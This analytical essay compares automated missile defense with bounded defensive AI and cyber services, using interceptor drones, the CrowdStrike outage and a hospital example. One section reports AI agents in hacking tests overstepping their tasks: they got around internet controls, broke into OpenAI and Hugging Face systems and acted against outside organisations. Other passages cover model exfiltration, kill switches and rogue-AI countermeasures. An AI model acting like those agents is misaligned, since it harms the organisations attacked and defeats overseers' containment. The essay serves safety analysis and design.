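Makers of interceptor drones are automating more of the flight. Many Ukrainian developers had already automated the final approach, partly because of jamming. A drone that steers itself for the last kilometer can still hit its target if it loses its radio link, and Russia has begun putting jammers on Shaheds, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). MaXon automated the earlier stages because bad weather made manual interception difficult and a crew could pursue only one target at a time. Vesti.bg's *Руските дронове са изправени пред ново предизвикателство* (2026) reports that in November 2026 another Ukrainian company presented a version of its SPYS interceptor that takes off automatically and flies to a preset area.

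The way targets are chosen has changed much less. A person still selects or confirms the target in each of the Ukrainian systems whose procedure is publicly known. So the evidence supports a modest version of the drift claim, in which machines do more of the flying but people still decide whether to attack.

Faster drones could weaken that arrangement. An interceptor flying at 450 km/h closes on a 400 km/h drone from behind at only 50 km/h, so it takes 72 seconds to cover the last kilometer, and the operator has time to look at the target. If the drone flies at 500 km/h, the interceptor can't catch it from behind and has to meet it from the front or side. Head-on, the two would close at 950 km/h and cover the last kilometer in less than 4 seconds. The operator would have to confirm the target from radar before the camera could see it, or let the software confirm it.

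Operators face more pressure when there are many targets. MaXon wants one operator to manage several launch sites, possibly from hundreds of kilometers away. Its published combat trials involved single targets, so nobody has shown publicly how carefully one person could check dozens at once.

Recent results suggest that Ukraine can improve its defenses without giving up human selection of targets. Officials said Ukraine was stopping about 60 percent of jet-powered drones in early September, according to Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*. When an American satellite service that many fast interceptors depend on was disrupted for part of October, the rate fell only from 77 to about 74 percent. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) gives 76 percent for most of 3 November. Over all of October, a third got through,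 according to Katola's *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (2026). All these rates include kills by guns, fighters and missiles, so they don't show how much the interceptor drones contributed.

Lower costs may eventually encourage the use of hunting weapons, which search for and attack targets on their own. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for enemy ships by itself, but never used it in combat. Scharre, whom Deveraux quotes, argues that commanders hesitate to fire such expensive weapons without knowing where the target is. A reusable interceptor removes much of that hesitation. TechRadar's *A Ukrainian aircraft is now hunting Russian kamikaze drones with jet power* describes one that flies home after a miss, and SPYS can also return, recharge and fly again if its operators don't find a target. SPYS would become a hunting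 weapon if its makers let its software search for targets and attack whatever it recognized.

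## Why physical threats are easier to bound than AI threats

Even an interceptor drone that hunted for targets by itself would be looking for a solid object with a position and a top speed. Network defenders have no such object to look for, although others have compared their work to air defense for years. In November 2012, when Israel was under attack from both rockets and hackers, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the country needed a digital Iron Dome. In *Active Cyber Defense*, Denning and Strawser adapted the US military's definition of active air and missile defense by replacing "air and missile" with "cyber". They compare incoming missiles to hostile packets, the small units in which networks carry data.

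Denning and Strawser, writing mainly about ethics, conclude that many automatic cyber defenses are acceptable because they do little or no harm. But keeping a defense within limits also requires conditions that separate attacks from ordinary activity. Missile defenders can draw several such conditions from physics, and most of them have no good equivalent in software.

### Motion, place and direction

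A missile cannot jump from one place to another. If it flies at 850 m/s and the radar scans once a second, it moves at most 850 meters between scans. This is why the computer can link separate echoes into one track, and why the crew gets any warning.

An intruder who logs in with a stolen password makes no visible approach. The attack that follows can be far faster than a missile, since a packet crosses the Atlantic in about 30 milliseconds. Denning and Strawser argue that some cyber defenses must be automatic to work, such as those against an attack meant to make a power generator explode.

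A software attack can also be much slower than a missile attack. A missile arrives or falls within minutes, but hostile software can lie idle for months. In March 2011, an antivirus program flagged a file on a Georgian government computer. Officials found 300 to 400 infected machines in key agencies, and when they blocked the hacker's first approach, the hacker tried another. A rule based on only a few seconds of behavior, like Phalanx's three tests, would miss most of such a campaign.

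A radar track shows an object's course as well as its position, so a crew can ignore anything flying away and set aside a corridor for its own aircraft. On a network, the nearest equivalent of a position is the address of the computer that sent the data, which is a poor guide to who is responsible. Denning and Strawser note that most attackers work through machines they have already broken into. Coreflood, a criminal network that US authorities disrupted in 2011, consisted of more than two million infected computers belonging to its victims. One address can also carry both hostile and legitimate traffic, so blocking it may cut off innocent people.

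"Inbound" means even less when the threat starts behind the outer defenses, as with an AI agent that a company runs on its own servers.

### Signatures and innocent look-alikes

Inside the atmosphere, where Patriot works, a decoy has to be fast and heavy to pass for a ballistic missile. Changing a hostile program's appearance takes almost no effort. Antivirus software compares files with a database of *signatures*, patterns found in known hostile programs. Altering a few bytes may defeat an exact match without changing what the program does.

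Imitating how someone types is harder than stealing their password. Denning and Strawser describe a US military research program that sought to check computer users continuously by how they typed and moved the mouse. The system could end a session if the pattern stopped matching the user's, but an employee with an injured hand might also fail the check.

In the harder cases, hostile and innocent behavior are identical. Suppose an accountant logs in from a hotel at 2 a.m. and downloads 5,000 files for an audit. A thief with her password might do the same. The defense could measure every detail correctly and still fail to tell the two apart, because they differ only in who is typing and why.

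Few innocent objects fly fast and straight at a warship, but innocent logins and file transfers vastly outnumber hostile ones. A large company might have a million harmless actions and ten hostile ones a day. If its software catches all ten but wrongly blocks one in 1,000 harmless actions, it will block 1,000 of them a day, and 99 percent of its blocks will be mistakes. To bring that share down to Patriot's 18 percent in 2003, it could wrongly block only about one in 455,000 harmless actions.

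These mistakes harm the defender. If the software blocks the accountant, the company may miss a legal deadline. Denning and Strawser's worst case is a defense that blocks traffic needed by a hospital's life-support system or a power plant. Attackers can also provoke such mistakes. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker can lock out a company's staff by deliberately entering wrong passwords.

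### Attackers that are not used up

An intercepted missile is gone, and the enemy has to build another. A blocked login costs the attacker almost nothing. If each new attempt has one chance in 1,000 of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and more than 99 percent after 5,000. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a sound filter will stop every minor variation on a method it covers. But an attacker who can make thousands of attempts can also vary the methods.

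For most of the history of cyberattacks, a shortage of skilled people has limited them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the RAND think tank, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that AI will relieve this shortage, which he considers the main reason cyberattacks have achieved so little strategically.

Unlike rockets, software can copy itself. If an air defense destroys 99 percent of 1,000 rockets, ten get through and the attack is over. If a security team removes 99 percent of 1,000 copies of a hostile program, and the ten that remain double every hour, there will be 1,000 again in less than seven hours. Small programs can spread this way more easily than large AI models, which need specialized chips to run.

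### When the defense is over

A Patriot interception ends within minutes at most, and the crew can usually tell from radar whether the target is still coming. The operation against Coreflood, a network of infected computers, had no such end point. With a court's permission, the authorities replaced the servers controlling the computers with servers that told the hostile program to stop. The program started again whenever an infected computer rebooted, so the new servers had to keep repeating the command. The authorities did not delete the program remotely, partly because they feared damaging the computers. Even when a network shows no hostile activity, its defenders may not know whether an intruder has left or is waiting.

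Defenses against AI threats are themselves software, like the threats, so an attacker may be able to take them over. A missile can destroy a Patriot battery but can't take control of it. Security software runs on the computers it protects, often with access to nearly everything on them, and an attacker who takes it over gains that access. An AI agent used as a defender may also have to read text written by the attacker and could follow instructions hidden there.

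### The CrowdStrike outage

Security software can do great harm without any attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a routine update to Falcon, a product that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, according to TechTarget. Airlines canceled flights, and the outage disrupted hospitals and government agencies.

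According to The Hacker News (2024), the cause was a missing input. CrowdStrike had introduced a new type of detection rule for attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data. The new type required 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

The faulty file disabled an average of about 109,000 machines a minute in the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it. The withdrawal did little for machines that could not stay on long enough to receive a correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff in many organizations had to repair each computer by hand. Recovery took days, and CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says about 99 percent of its Windows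 sensors were back online by 29 July.

The Falcon failure resembled fratricide in its effect, since a trusted defense disabled the computers it was supposed to protect, but Falcon had not misidentified them as threats. An April 2010 update from the antivirus company McAfee was closer to the Patriot shootdowns. It misidentified a normal Windows file as a virus, and computers around the world crashed or kept restarting.

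The 2024 CrowdStrike outage was so large because nothing limited the faulty update's effects. Unlike a Patriot battery's supply of missiles, the update could be copied any number of times, and it went to customers everywhere at nearly the same time. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the company added a check to stop Falcon from reading beyond the inputs it has, and hired two outside companies to review its code and release process. It also decided to release updates like the faulty one in stages. If it had sent that update to 1 percent of the machines first and waited to see what happened, the update might have disabled only about 85,000 computers. Waiting, however, leaves the other 99 percent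 without protection against a new attack for longer.

### AI agents that left their assigned tasks

Falcon failed while staying within its assigned task, but in July 2026 AI agents went beyond theirs. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that several models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It found no sign that anyone had told them to attack Hugging Face, and traced much of the behavior to agents trying to pass the test by unintended means and persisting with tasks they couldn't solve.

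Outside researchers supported the basic account. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. The investigation covered only part of the incident, because OpenAI had asked the researchers to limit it to 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

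A team inside OpenAI had noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not see its significance. They had an affected system rebuilt and resumed testing, and agents soon regained unauthorized internet access. As with Patriot before 2003 and the *Gettysburg*'s faulty IFF, the people who needed to know about the problem didn't know enough about it.

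The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behavior that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs that involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These proportions aren't general failure rates, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

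AISI had also made the behavior more likely. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible without going outside its limits. AISI could not say how far the agents understood that their actions were real. It found no resulting harm. It stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

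These agents were asked to attack something in a test, so their behavior is weak evidence of how often a defensive agent would exceed its task, but it is more useful for judging what kind of limit works. Their task was narrow, but they had general abilities and enough access to pursue it in ways nobody had approved. Phalanx can misjudge a target, but it cannot leave the ship or take control of another gun. AISI concluded that containment should not rely on a model to respect its boundaries.

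The incidents also blur the distinction between friendly and hostile. IFF works because knowing who owns an aircraft is usually enough to decide whether to shoot. OpenAI owned the agents that attacked its systems, so a correct ownership check would have identified them as friendly during the attack. There may also have been no hostile intent to detect. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

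### What software makes easier

Digital defenders also have advantages over missile crews. Most importantly, they can undo many of their mistakes. A blocked sender can send the data again, and a technician can reconnect an isolated laptop, but nobody could undo the shot that killed the Tornado's crew. Denning and Strawser point out that a defense can often delete hostile packets or divert them to a log, which, unlike intercepting a missile, drops no debris on people.

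The formula used earlier to compare Safeguard with Patriot justifies acting on weak evidence when a mistaken response does much less harm than a missed attack. If isolating a laptop for an hour costs $100 and a missed intrusion costs $1 million, isolating it is worthwhile when the chance of a real intrusion is above about 0.01 percent. If the machine runs a hospital's drug pumps and isolating it would do as much harm as the intrusion, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Denning and Strawser write that if automating a defense creates too great a risk of unacceptable harm, people should not automate it, even if the defense then becomes useless.

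Cyber defenses are also cheaper to test than missile defenses. The Navy has run about 50 SM-3 tests since 2002. A company can run a new rule against ten million recorded logins overnight, and if the rule wrongly blocks none of them, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the rule errs on fewer than 3 in 10 million logins of the same kind. That estimate may not hold for future logins, because new software can change what a normal login looks like, and an attacker can look for cases missing from the recordings. Computers can also log every action a defense takes, so people can check those actions later, provided the attacker can't alter the log.

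Some digital defenses already have envelopes about as narrow as Phalanx's. A *packet filter* blocks traffic based on simple features such as its source or the service it is trying to reach. Denning and Strawser count a fixed filter as passive, like armor, but an active defense can add a rule to it after detecting hostile traffic. Most antivirus and intrusion-prevention systems divide work between people and software much as an Aegis captain does when using doctrine. People decide which signatures to include and how the software may respond, and the software detects threats and makes the first response automatically.

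Security products can also cut one machine off from the network. A company might write this rule, which has the same form as a doctrine statement:

> IF a laptop tries to contact more than 200 other machines within one minute AND is not on the list of machines used for maintenance, THEN disconnect it from everything except the security team's server for 30 minutes. Disconnect no more than five laptops an hour without approval.

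The rule limits inputs, effects and duration. Even if its measurements are wrong, it can disconnect at most 120 laptops a day, provided the program enforcing the limit works. An attacker could exploit the limit by infecting six laptops at once, much as a saturation attack exploits a shortage of engagement channels. A patient intruder could also avoid triggering the rule by contacting only 100 machines a minute.

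Many such defenses can work together. A paper also called *Active Cyber Defense*, written at the US National Security Agency, proposes integrating and automating many separate services so that they respond at the speed of an attack. This is close to Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services, but the connections between services need their own limits. A detector that wrongly labels 10,000 machines as infected does little damage if it only sends a report, but a great deal if another service automatically disconnects every machine on the list.

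### Limits on chips, power and links

An AI model is software, but it has to run on physical hardware. Large models need many specialized chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are much easier to find than code. Governments could track the chips by monitoring shipments and inventories. The operator of a data center can cut its power or disconnect its cables without knowing the model's objective.

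Network links can restore a speed limit for some AI threats. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. Copying it out would take more than 11 days over a connection limited to 1 megabyte a second, and about 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second. Few legitimate transfers out of a data center would be that large, so a defender could watch for this one much as a radar crew watches for a ballistic missile. The limit would do little against an agent that stayed inside and did harm through short messages, for example by sending out a stolen password, which is only a few bytes long.

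Switching off a widely distributed system is harder. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull". After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it wanted shutdown procedures that would work without human action in severe cases. An automatic shutdown has a narrow effect because it only stops things, but deciding when to trigger it may require another AI system to interpret what the agents are doing.

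Once a hostile AI has spread around the world, the physical options for stopping it would do great damage and might still fail. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, considers this extreme case. One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions, and ordinary buildings might still shield the computers inside. Shutting down the whole internet would be extremely difficult, would cripple services people depend on, and would probably not be fully effective.

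Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as dividing up networks and cutting power to data centers, though he thinks they are likely to be critical parts of a wider strategy. These measures have to be in place before the AI spreads. RAND also ran an exercise four times in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants prioritized rapid analysis, resilience and advance planning.

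### Which defensive tasks resemble missile defense

A digital task is most like missile defense when the threat has a measurable feature that innocent activity rarely has, and when the response is small and ends on its own.

| Defensive task | Like missile defense | Unlike missile defense |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering a flood of junk traffic | The volume is measurable, and the defender can lift the block | Victims' computers may be sending the traffic |
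| Stopping a large AI model from leaving a data center | It has a known size and must use known links | Someone may split it up or carry it out on a disk |
| Isolating one infected laptop | The action affects one machine for a set time | Maintenance software may behave in the same way |
| Blocking known hostile programs | The rule is fixed and easy to test | The attacker can cheaply alter the program |
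| Deciding whether a user or agent is exceeding its authority | The response can be limited to a pause | Innocent and hostile actions can be identical |
| Finding and removing an intruder from a whole network | Very little | The search needs broad access and has no clear end |
| Hunting a rogue AI on other people's computers | Almost nothing | The defender must spread and adapt as its target does |

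The fifth task, pausing suspicious actions and asking a person about them, is probably the most common and the hardest to classify. A program that does this would stay bounded in what it can do, but it would need a broad understanding of what is normal and would often be wrong. Staff who received 1,000 false alarms a day would soon approve everything, much like Hawley's over-trusting Patriot operators.

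Limits are harder to set in advance when the defender must remove an intruder from a whole network. Each discovery may lead to a machine or an account that nobody had listed, so the defender needs permission to search more widely. Denning and Strawser distinguish *internal* defenses, whose effects stay within an organization's own network, from *external* ones. That boundary is useful because it depends on who owns the network instead of guesses about intent. They also argue that a defender can usually stop an attack by blocking packets, removing hostile programs and repairing weaknesses, without breaking into the attacker's computers.

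An AI that hunted a rogue AI across the internet would lack even that boundary. Vermeer calls such "hunter/killer" AI more targeted than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but still speculative. It might not work against a sophisticated opponent, and people could lose control of it too.

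## The argument by analogy, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument from air defense to bounded defensive AI has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Automated air defenses work at machine speed against intelligent opponents.
2. They do so without open-ended goals.
3. Their bounds, rather than luck, explain why their failures stayed limited.
4. Developers can give defensive AI services bounds of the same kind.
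5. Competition and institutional pressure will not remove those bounds.
6. Therefore, bounded services can do much of the work of defensive AI.

### Drexler's claims about security

Drexler reached a similar conclusion in his 2019 report without relying on air defense. He mentions defensive missiles only in passing, as a case where computers respond so much faster than people that armed forces will let the computers decide. He expects the same for other fast "tactical" actions but not for strategy, where quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for leaders to choose among. Leaders can also approve a strategy in advance that includes an immediate response, as American nuclear strategy does.

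Drexler argues that people can prepare for rogue AI, because before anyone builds a superintelligent agent with its own goals, they will have, or could have, equally capable services. Some of these services would design attacks and others defenses, in simulations that favored the attacker. People would then deploy the best defenses with far more resources than any likely attacker had. Surveillance would establish how much physical harm untrusted parties could do, and security services would step in before those parties became a threat. A superintelligent agent would have no special power in such a world, because that power comes from being far more capable than everyone else.

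Much of this plan depends on watching and limiting physical things, which are easier to bound than software. For software, Drexler points out that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. But a proof covers only the properties that someone specified, and an attacker who logs in with a stolen password may violate none of them. Drexler calls his account an abstract sketch and leaves the political questions open.

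In his argument about oversight, Drexler distinguishes three human roles. *Participation* means working inside a process, which can slow it down. *Guidance* means setting its goals and judging its results, and *monitoring* means watching for danger and intervening. Guidance and monitoring need not cause delays. However, he is discussing basic AI research, and says that applications acting directly on the world raise different concerns. A program that disconnects computers during an attack is one such application. Monitoring it is much like supervising a Patriot battery in automatic mode, which people do badly.

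### Speed against intelligent opponents

A Phalanx gun stopped a Houthi missile about a mile from the *Gravely*, when sailors had almost no time to respond. The interception is good evidence for premise 1.

Most of the intelligence in a missile attack comes from the people who planned it. After launch, a missile usually follows a set course or a simple homing rule. The defending computer has to intercept a fast object, while people on both sides have weeks or months to study what happened and change their methods. Some missiles maneuver or release decoys in flight, but people chose those tactics beforehand. An AI attacker could invent a new method during the attack, so air defense supports the claim about speed better than the claim about intelligent opponents.

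### What people supply

Premise 2 is well supported. Phalanx and Patriot count as agents under the broadest definitions, but neither system learns during operation or finds new ways to achieve a goal.

A critic can accept this and still reject the analogy, on the grounds that interceptors can do without open-ended goals because the armed forces around them have such goals. People set the strategy by deciding what to defend, adapt by rewriting the rules, and show restraint by holding fire. Air defense would then show only that an organization of flexible, goal-directed people can make good use of a bounded tool.

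This is historically accurate, but its relevance to AI depends on how quickly people would have to supply each of these things. People can easily keep control of strategy, because which of a hospital's computers matter most rarely changes in the middle of an attack. Restraint is harder to leave to them, because the people who could have stopped mistaken shots often lacked the information to do so. A cap on how much a service can do at once would at least give people more time to get that information.

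Adaptation is the most difficult. If an attacker finds a new weakness every *T* hours and people take *R* hours to fix each one, the defense has an open gap for a fraction *R*/*T* of the time, or all of the time if *R* is at least *T*. In 1991, corrected software reached Dhahran about 15 days after Israel warned about Patriot's clock. A defense that slow would be exposed a quarter of the time against an enemy who found a new weakness every 60 days. A software team that needed 12 hours for each fix would never catch up with an AI attacker that found a new weakness every 6 hours.

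An AI system could rewrite the rules faster, but the defense as a whole would then be closer to an agent. One compromise is to let the system change its rules only within outer limits that people control. For example, it could add an address to a blocklist but not raise the limit on how many addresses it may block. An Aegis crew does something similar when it switches between doctrine packages it has already tested. But an attack that requires a response beyond the outer limits will succeed until a person acts.

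### Bounds or luck

The best support for premise 3 comes from comparing the Patriot failures with the faulty CrowdStrike update. A faulty Patriot battery could not copy itself or obtain more missiles, and commanders restricted every battery in Iraq with an order. The CrowdStrike update had no such limits and disabled millions of computers.

Luck also played a large part. The *Gettysburg*'s second missile missed its jet by a plane length or two, and the rounds that hit the *Missouri* killed nobody. Luck could also make things worse, as when a real jet was in the path of an interceptor launched at a false track near Karbala. Some failures were large. The crews that shot down Flights 655 and 752 killed 466 people with a few missiles, while operating well within the physical limits of their weapons.

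A bound on effects sets a ceiling on the harm, and luck and human decisions determine how far below it the harm stays. A Patriot battery with 24 missiles could in principle have destroyed 24 aircraft, and about 60 batteries took part in the 2003 war. Those ceilings don't explain why the coalition lost two jets instead of twenty. Losses stayed low partly because commanders restricted the batteries, and partly because Iraq didn't launch more ballistic missiles, so the restrictions did no harm. Premise 3 is therefore true of the worst possible outcome but not of the actual number of deaths, so designers of an AI service should set the ceiling at a level of harm they could accept.

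### Bounds of the same kind

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that complex tasks divide neatly. Writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, for example, required him to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went. Removing an intruder from a network is probably similar, because what a defender finds on one machine changes what to look for on the next. Ngo thinks that if people insisted on specifying or even understanding each component's role, their system would lose to one that had learned its own internal structure.

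He also asks what would combine the services when something new happened. An "overseer" service would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out long, complex plans. If it were goal-oriented, it could use all the bounded services to pursue its goals.

Ngo guessed that Drexler would break the overseer into bounded services too, and that the two would then disagree about whether the result could compete. Drexler's later writing moves in that direction. He proposed "open agencies", in which people guide the work and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems. In a June 2025 essay in *AI Prospects*, he wrote that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of two years of his articles, he still holds that structured workflows can steer superintelligent capabilities without autonomous agents.

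This is a good answer for designing a new drug or a power station, where people have time to compare plans, but it is less convincing for an attack that is over in seconds. Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that connected services could develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his work, lists when people might still want agents as one of the questions he has left underexplored.

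Premise 4 is strongest for limits on effects and duration. A network switch can count disconnections and end each one after half an hour without any analysis of the attack. Limits on inputs are weaker, because hostile and innocent behavior on a network can be identical. The limit has to be on what the service can reach and do, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that assigning a narrow task is not enough.

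### Pressure on the bounds

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will favor systems that act. A *tool AI*, in this debate, only produces information for people to use, while an *agent AI* takes actions itself. Branwen, an independent writer, bases part of the argument on *Amdahl's law*, which describes how the slowest step limits a process. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time and engineers make the rest *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

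1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

The speedup from faster computing can never exceed 1/*h*, where *h* is the fraction of the original response time spent on human approval. Suppose a defense takes 10 seconds to respond, 9 of them for human approval. An infinitely fast computer would only reduce the total to 9 seconds, but removing the approval step would reduce it to 1 second. As the computer gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the remaining delay.

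Branwen's examples include the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. Such firms can't keep many people in the loop, which also makes it hard for people to intervene when something goes wrong. In chess, teams of people and computers once beat computers alone. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because of human errors by their opponents, even clicking on the wrong move.

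A second argument is that an agent may learn more from less data, because it can choose which data to examine and which experiments to run. Because it can also choose not to act, it can do everything a tool can. Branwen concludes that agents will be more useful and more intelligent than tools.

Ngo expects similar pressure inside companies. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and may eventually give the whole system a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them.

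Branwen's main target, however, is AI that only gives advice, and a bounded service can act. The speed argument is a strong reason to expect people to stop approving each action, but a much weaker reason to expect them to remove a cap on effects, since a computer can check a numerical cap almost instantly. Branwen also accepts that laws, fear of disaster and worries about correlated failures could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

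Premise 5 is too optimistic as a general prediction, though air defense offers evidence on both sides. The Army first advised against Patriot's automatic mode but later relied on it, and the 1997 limits on missile defense tests never came into force. On the other hand, Pentagon leaders refused to field LOCAAS, and people still choose the targets for Ukrainian interceptor drones. Human approval seems to disappear first where time is shortest, while other limits can last longer if someone has the authority to enforce them. Even a cap on effects will come under pressure during a saturation attack, when it stops the defense from doing more.

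### Six design rules

The failures of earlier defenses suggest rules for choosing bounds and keeping them in place.

| Rule | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Limit effects as well as inputs | The *El Paso*'s gun fired at wreckage and hit the ship behind it; CrowdStrike's update reached millions of computers |
| Require a second, independent source for classification | One broken transponder made the Tornado look like a missile and left the crew with no evidence that it was friendly |
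| Set the error budget by the ratio of friendly to hostile objects | Patriot's automation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile |
| Make permissions expire | The Patriot at Dhahran ran for more than 100 hours without a restart |
| Show what each mode change will do before it takes effect | In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, an order to prepare the launchers fired one |
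| Require fresh approval for new missions | Patriot inherited its automatic mode from a defense against nuclear warheads |

The rules have drawbacks. Waiting for a second source takes time, and that source may be broken, as the *Gettysburg*'s backup was. The service therefore has to alert its operators when a source is down, and designers have to decide in advance what it may do in that case.

Expiry dates can also cause trouble if a permission runs out during an attack. Drexler's *Security without dystopia* (2024) recommends revocable permissions for oversight systems. Expiry is stricter, because a revocable permission lasts until somebody notices a reason to withdraw it.

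### A hospital network

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 ordinary computers and 200 others that control equipment such as drug pumps. These numbers are invented. A security service may isolate an ordinary computer from the network, as in the laptop rule described earlier.

The service checks each ordinary computer once an hour, making 120,000 checks a day. A real infection occurs once every ten days. Software on the computers detects 95 percent of infections but raises a false alarm in one out of every 10,000 checks. That produces 12 false alarms a day, so only about 0.8 percent of alarms are real.

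Suppose a wrongful isolation does $2,000 of harm, mostly by delaying care, and a missed infection does $100,000. Under the formula used earlier for Patriot and Safeguard, isolating a computer is worthwhile when the chance of a real infection is above about 2 percent. After a single alarm, the chance is still below that threshold.

The hospital therefore adds a second source, traffic records from its network switches. An intruder who controls a computer can interfere with its software more easily than with the switches. Suppose these records confirm 90 percent of real alarms and 0.5 percent of false ones. If the two sources share a weakness, such as mistaking the same maintenance program for an attack, the records might confirm 10 percent of false alarms instead.

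| | One source | Two independent sources | Two sources with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful isolations a year | 4,380 | 22 | 438 |
| Correct isolations a year | 35 | 31 | 31 |
| Chance that an isolation is correct | 0.8% | 59% | 7% |

The second source misses three or four infections a year that the first would have caught, but if it is independent of the first, it also prevents more than 4,300 wrongful isolations. If the two sources share a weakness, isolation would still be worthwhile on average, but the service would wrongly disconnect more than one computer a day, and the staff might start looking for ways around it.

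The switches enforce the laptop rule's limits of five isolations an hour and 30 minutes per isolation. They also allow only one isolation at a time on any ward. Even if a faulty update labeled every computer as infected, at most five would be offline at once. The cap applies to all the hospital's automated security services combined, so three services can't isolate five computers each.

The cap would be a problem in a fast outbreak. Suppose eight computers are infected and the service isolates five. If the number of infected machines still connected doubles every 10 minutes, the other three become six after 10 minutes and 192 after an hour. A person can approve a larger response, but the hospital has to keep someone on duty who can do so within minutes, even at 3 a.m. Before that person confirms, the screen shows what the response will do under current conditions, for example immediately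 take 140 computers offline, including six in the emergency department.

The service's authority to isolate computers expires after 12 hours. Before renewing it, a person checks that both sources are working. If nobody renews it, the service can only send alerts. Each isolation also ends after 30 minutes unless a person extends it. This automatically reverses mistaken isolations, but it can put an infected computer back on the network if nobody responds.

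After a successful year, an administrator might want to add the 200 computers that control medical equipment. The hospital should treat this as a new mission, even if it requires changing only one line of software. If wrongly isolating one of these machines could do $1 million of harm and a missed infection still does $100,000, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. Even if the two-source alarms were as accurate on these machines, they would be right only 59 percent of the time, so the service should alert a person and leave the machines connected.
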